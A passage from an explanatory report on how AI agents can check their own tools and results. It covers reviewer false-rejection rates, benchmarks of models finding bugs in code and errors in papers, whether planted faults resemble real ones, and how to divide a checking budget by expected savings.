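where *p* is the share of tools that are defective, *d* is the share of defective tools that the reviewer rejects and *f* is the share of sound tools that it rejects. If half of the tools were defective, the same reviewer's rejections would be right 63 percent of the time.

Many of the other 551 rejections would still lead to better tests. But an agent checking whether its existing results are wrong needs a way to find the 49.

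Suppose a second check flags 80 percent of defective tools and 5 percent of sound ones, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. Applied to the 600 rejected tools, the check will flag about 39 defective and 28 sound ones, so about 59 percent of the tools that fail both checks are defective. But the second check also clears ten defective tools, so an agent that releases every tool the check clears will let through 11 defective tools instead of one. It is safer to use the second check to decide which rejections to investigate first.

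The gain will be smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, as separate models often do. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of correct and faulty versions of 114 chip designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs rejected ranged from 2 to 59 percent across the 12 models. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because all five answers agreed on 93 to 94 percent of the designs. A vote among three models from different providers was right 97.4 percent of the time, the same as the best single model.

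Asking for the reason before the verdict helped the weaker reviewers far more than the stronger ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent when it had to trace the logic before giving a verdict, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. When asked for the verdict first, Gemma 4 once approved a design and then explained why it was faulty.

A second check of a different kind should also share fewer errors with the first. For example, an agent could ask the reviewer for an input on which the tool gives a wrong answer, then run the tool on that input. This would filter out objections that only ask for more tests. The agent would still have to confirm that the reviewer's expected answer was right.

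### Reviewing one change and searching a whole program

Models do much worse when nobody tells them where to look. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 open-source projects, including NumPy and the astronomy library astropy, and asked them to find and fix as many bugs as possible. The projects contained 4,068 known bugs that maintainers later fixed. A repair counted if it passed hidden tests for that bug and broke no existing tests. The best agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7 percent of the bugs at an average cost of $72 per project.

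Lieret and colleagues then gave agents hints on 20 of the projects, which together had 684 bugs. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that finding the bugs was much harder than fixing them:

| What the agent received | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No hints | 4.8% |
| Names of the files to repair | 11.0% |
| Line numbers as well | 19.2% |
| Line numbers, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% |
| The users' original bug reports | 75.3% |
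| Bug reports and line numbers, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% |

Tests with errors planted in research papers give almost the opposite result. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces a classification of errors in policy evaluation research, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and a benchmark based on it. With one planted error per paper, the first reasoning models caught about 30 percent of the errors. About eighteen months later, in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex caught 99 percent. Over the past year, the lowest price of catching half of the errors fell about 90-fold.

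Detection rates were lower when a paper contained more than one error, and the models' stated confidence was too unreliable for choosing which papers a person should check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms with an earlier model, so there is no false-alarm rate for the model that produced the 99 percent figure.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the top performer in the SWE-sweep and CRED benchmarks and in Zhou's comparison of reviewers, so differences between models explain little of the gap between 4.7 and 99 percent. The tasks also differ in several ways. A reviewer of one paper or one code change has little to read, whereas the SWE-sweep projects average 292,000 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 13.4 percent of the bugs in projects with fewer than 100,000 lines, but 1.2 percent in those with more than 500,000. SWE-sweep agents also had to repair the bugs they found, and a project could contain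 as many as 239. A reviewer that can only accept or reject will catch many defects just by rejecting often. At the false-rejection rate in Zhou's comparison, random rejections would have caught 27 of the 47 defects.

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested models on a task of intermediate difficulty, in which they were given a paper and its code and asked to list the places where the two disagreed. The best models found 46.7 percent of 92 real mismatches, which came from users' reports and published attempts to reproduce the papers. The models had particular trouble with steps in the code that the paper left out.

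Agents can narrow an open-ended search by dividing it up. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used 2,457 bugs from 20 projects and required agents only to report bugs. Agents that searched a whole project in one session found less than 1 percent of the bugs. When Paina and colleagues split the files into small sets and ran a separate session on each, the best agent, again running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8 percent.

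Both searches undercount what the agents found because they include only bugs that maintainers fixed. In the PROBE test, at most 8.1 percent of any agent's reported bugs were on the list of fixed bugs, but a panel of models judged about 85 percent of a sample to be real. Agents reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons than maintainers had fixed, and fewer cases of unsupported input. Paina and colleagues suggest that people tend to notice visible failures, while agents find logical errors that make behaviour subtly wrong. If so, agents may be better at finding silent faults than their low scores suggest.

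### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

A detection rate for planted faults predicts the rate for real ones only if both are about equally hard to find. Mahmud tested this on 42 chip designs, each with one real bug written by a language model and one planted bug, called a mutant. The 12 reviewing models missed real bugs in 28 of 504 reviews and mutants in only 9. A mutant usually changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's real mistake sits in code that otherwise looks right. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, found a much larger gap. A score combining detection and false alarms fell by 92 percent when only real bugs counted. Its planted bugs came one at a time, followed familiar patterns and affected a median of five lines.

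Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes earlier research in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how well tests detect real faults, while faults planted by hand made the tests look worse than they were. Petrović and colleagues also found that mutants can represent many real faults. They examined past fixes of serious faults and found that mutation testing would have reported an uncaught mutant in the change that introduced the fault.

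Researchers measure the resemblance by comparing which tests fail. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the Ochiai coefficient for this. If *M* is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and *B* is the set that fail on the real bug, the coefficient is

|M ∩ B| / √(|M| × |B|).

The coefficient is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both programs and 0 if no test fails on both. If four tests fail on each program and two of those are the same, the coefficient is 0.5. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* cites research finding that mutants written by language models tend to resemble real bugs more closely than those made by fixed rules.

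For realistic faults, an agent can start with its own past failures or with documented ones, such as a search that stops at 1,000 records. Someone other than the designer of the checks should choose the faults because, as Canedo points out, people who pick faults for their own tests have the same blind spots in both. Each planted fault must also change how the tool behaves. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly faulty designs were equivalent to the correct versions and failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had seemed to miss.

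The number of planted faults also matters. A check that catches all 30 planted faults could still miss about 10 percent of similar ones. To show that the check misses less than 1 percent, an agent would need to plant about 300 faults and have the check catch them all.

### Dividing a budget between checks

Each additional bug tends to cost more to find. In the PROBE test, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, found 5.3 percent of the listed bugs for $8 at its lowest effort and 17.3 percent for $131 at its highest, or about 42 cents for each extra bug. GPT-5.6 Sol found 20.8 percent for $1,185, or about $12 more for each bug beyond Luna's highest total. These figures come from single runs and exclude the cost of reading thousands of reports.

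To decide which checks to run, an agent can estimate what each one saves:

expected saving = chance of the fault × share of such faults that the check catches × harm if the fault goes unnoticed.

It should compare this with the time the check takes, including time spent on false alarms. Provenance records help estimate the harm because they show how many results depend on a tool. In the following example, the reviewer's rates are those Zhou measured, and the other figures are invented. Harm, cost and saving are in minutes of work.

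| Check | Fault | Chance of fault | Share caught | Harm | Cost | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the records separately | Incomplete download | 10% | 90% | 300 | 1 | 27 |
| Review by another model | Wrong formula | 5% | 98% | 2,400 | 12 | 118 |
| Write a second program | Wrong formula | 5% | 70% | 2,400 | 40 | 84 |
| Rerun on another platform | Fault in a system library | 1% | 90% | 2,400 | 20 | 22 |

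The review itself takes one minute. The other 11 minutes are the average time spent on false alarms, if the agent spends 20 minutes on each one (0.95 × 0.58 × 20 ≈ 11).

If an agent had an hour and ranked the checks by time saved per minute spent, it would choose the count, the review and the second program, which take 53 minutes in total. But the review and the second program both look for a wrong formula. Once the agent has repaired what the review caught, a wrong formula remains in only 0.1 percent of cases, and the 40-minute second program would save less than 2 minutes. The 20-minute rerun would save 22 minutes, so it is now the better choice. An agent should therefore recalculate the savings after each check.

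The ranking also depends on the reviewer's 98 percent detection rate, which comes from planted defects. The best models caught only 47 percent of Baumgärtner and Gurevych's real mismatches. If the reviewer caught real errors at that rate, the second program would save 45 minutes, more than the 40 it takes, and would be worth writing after all.
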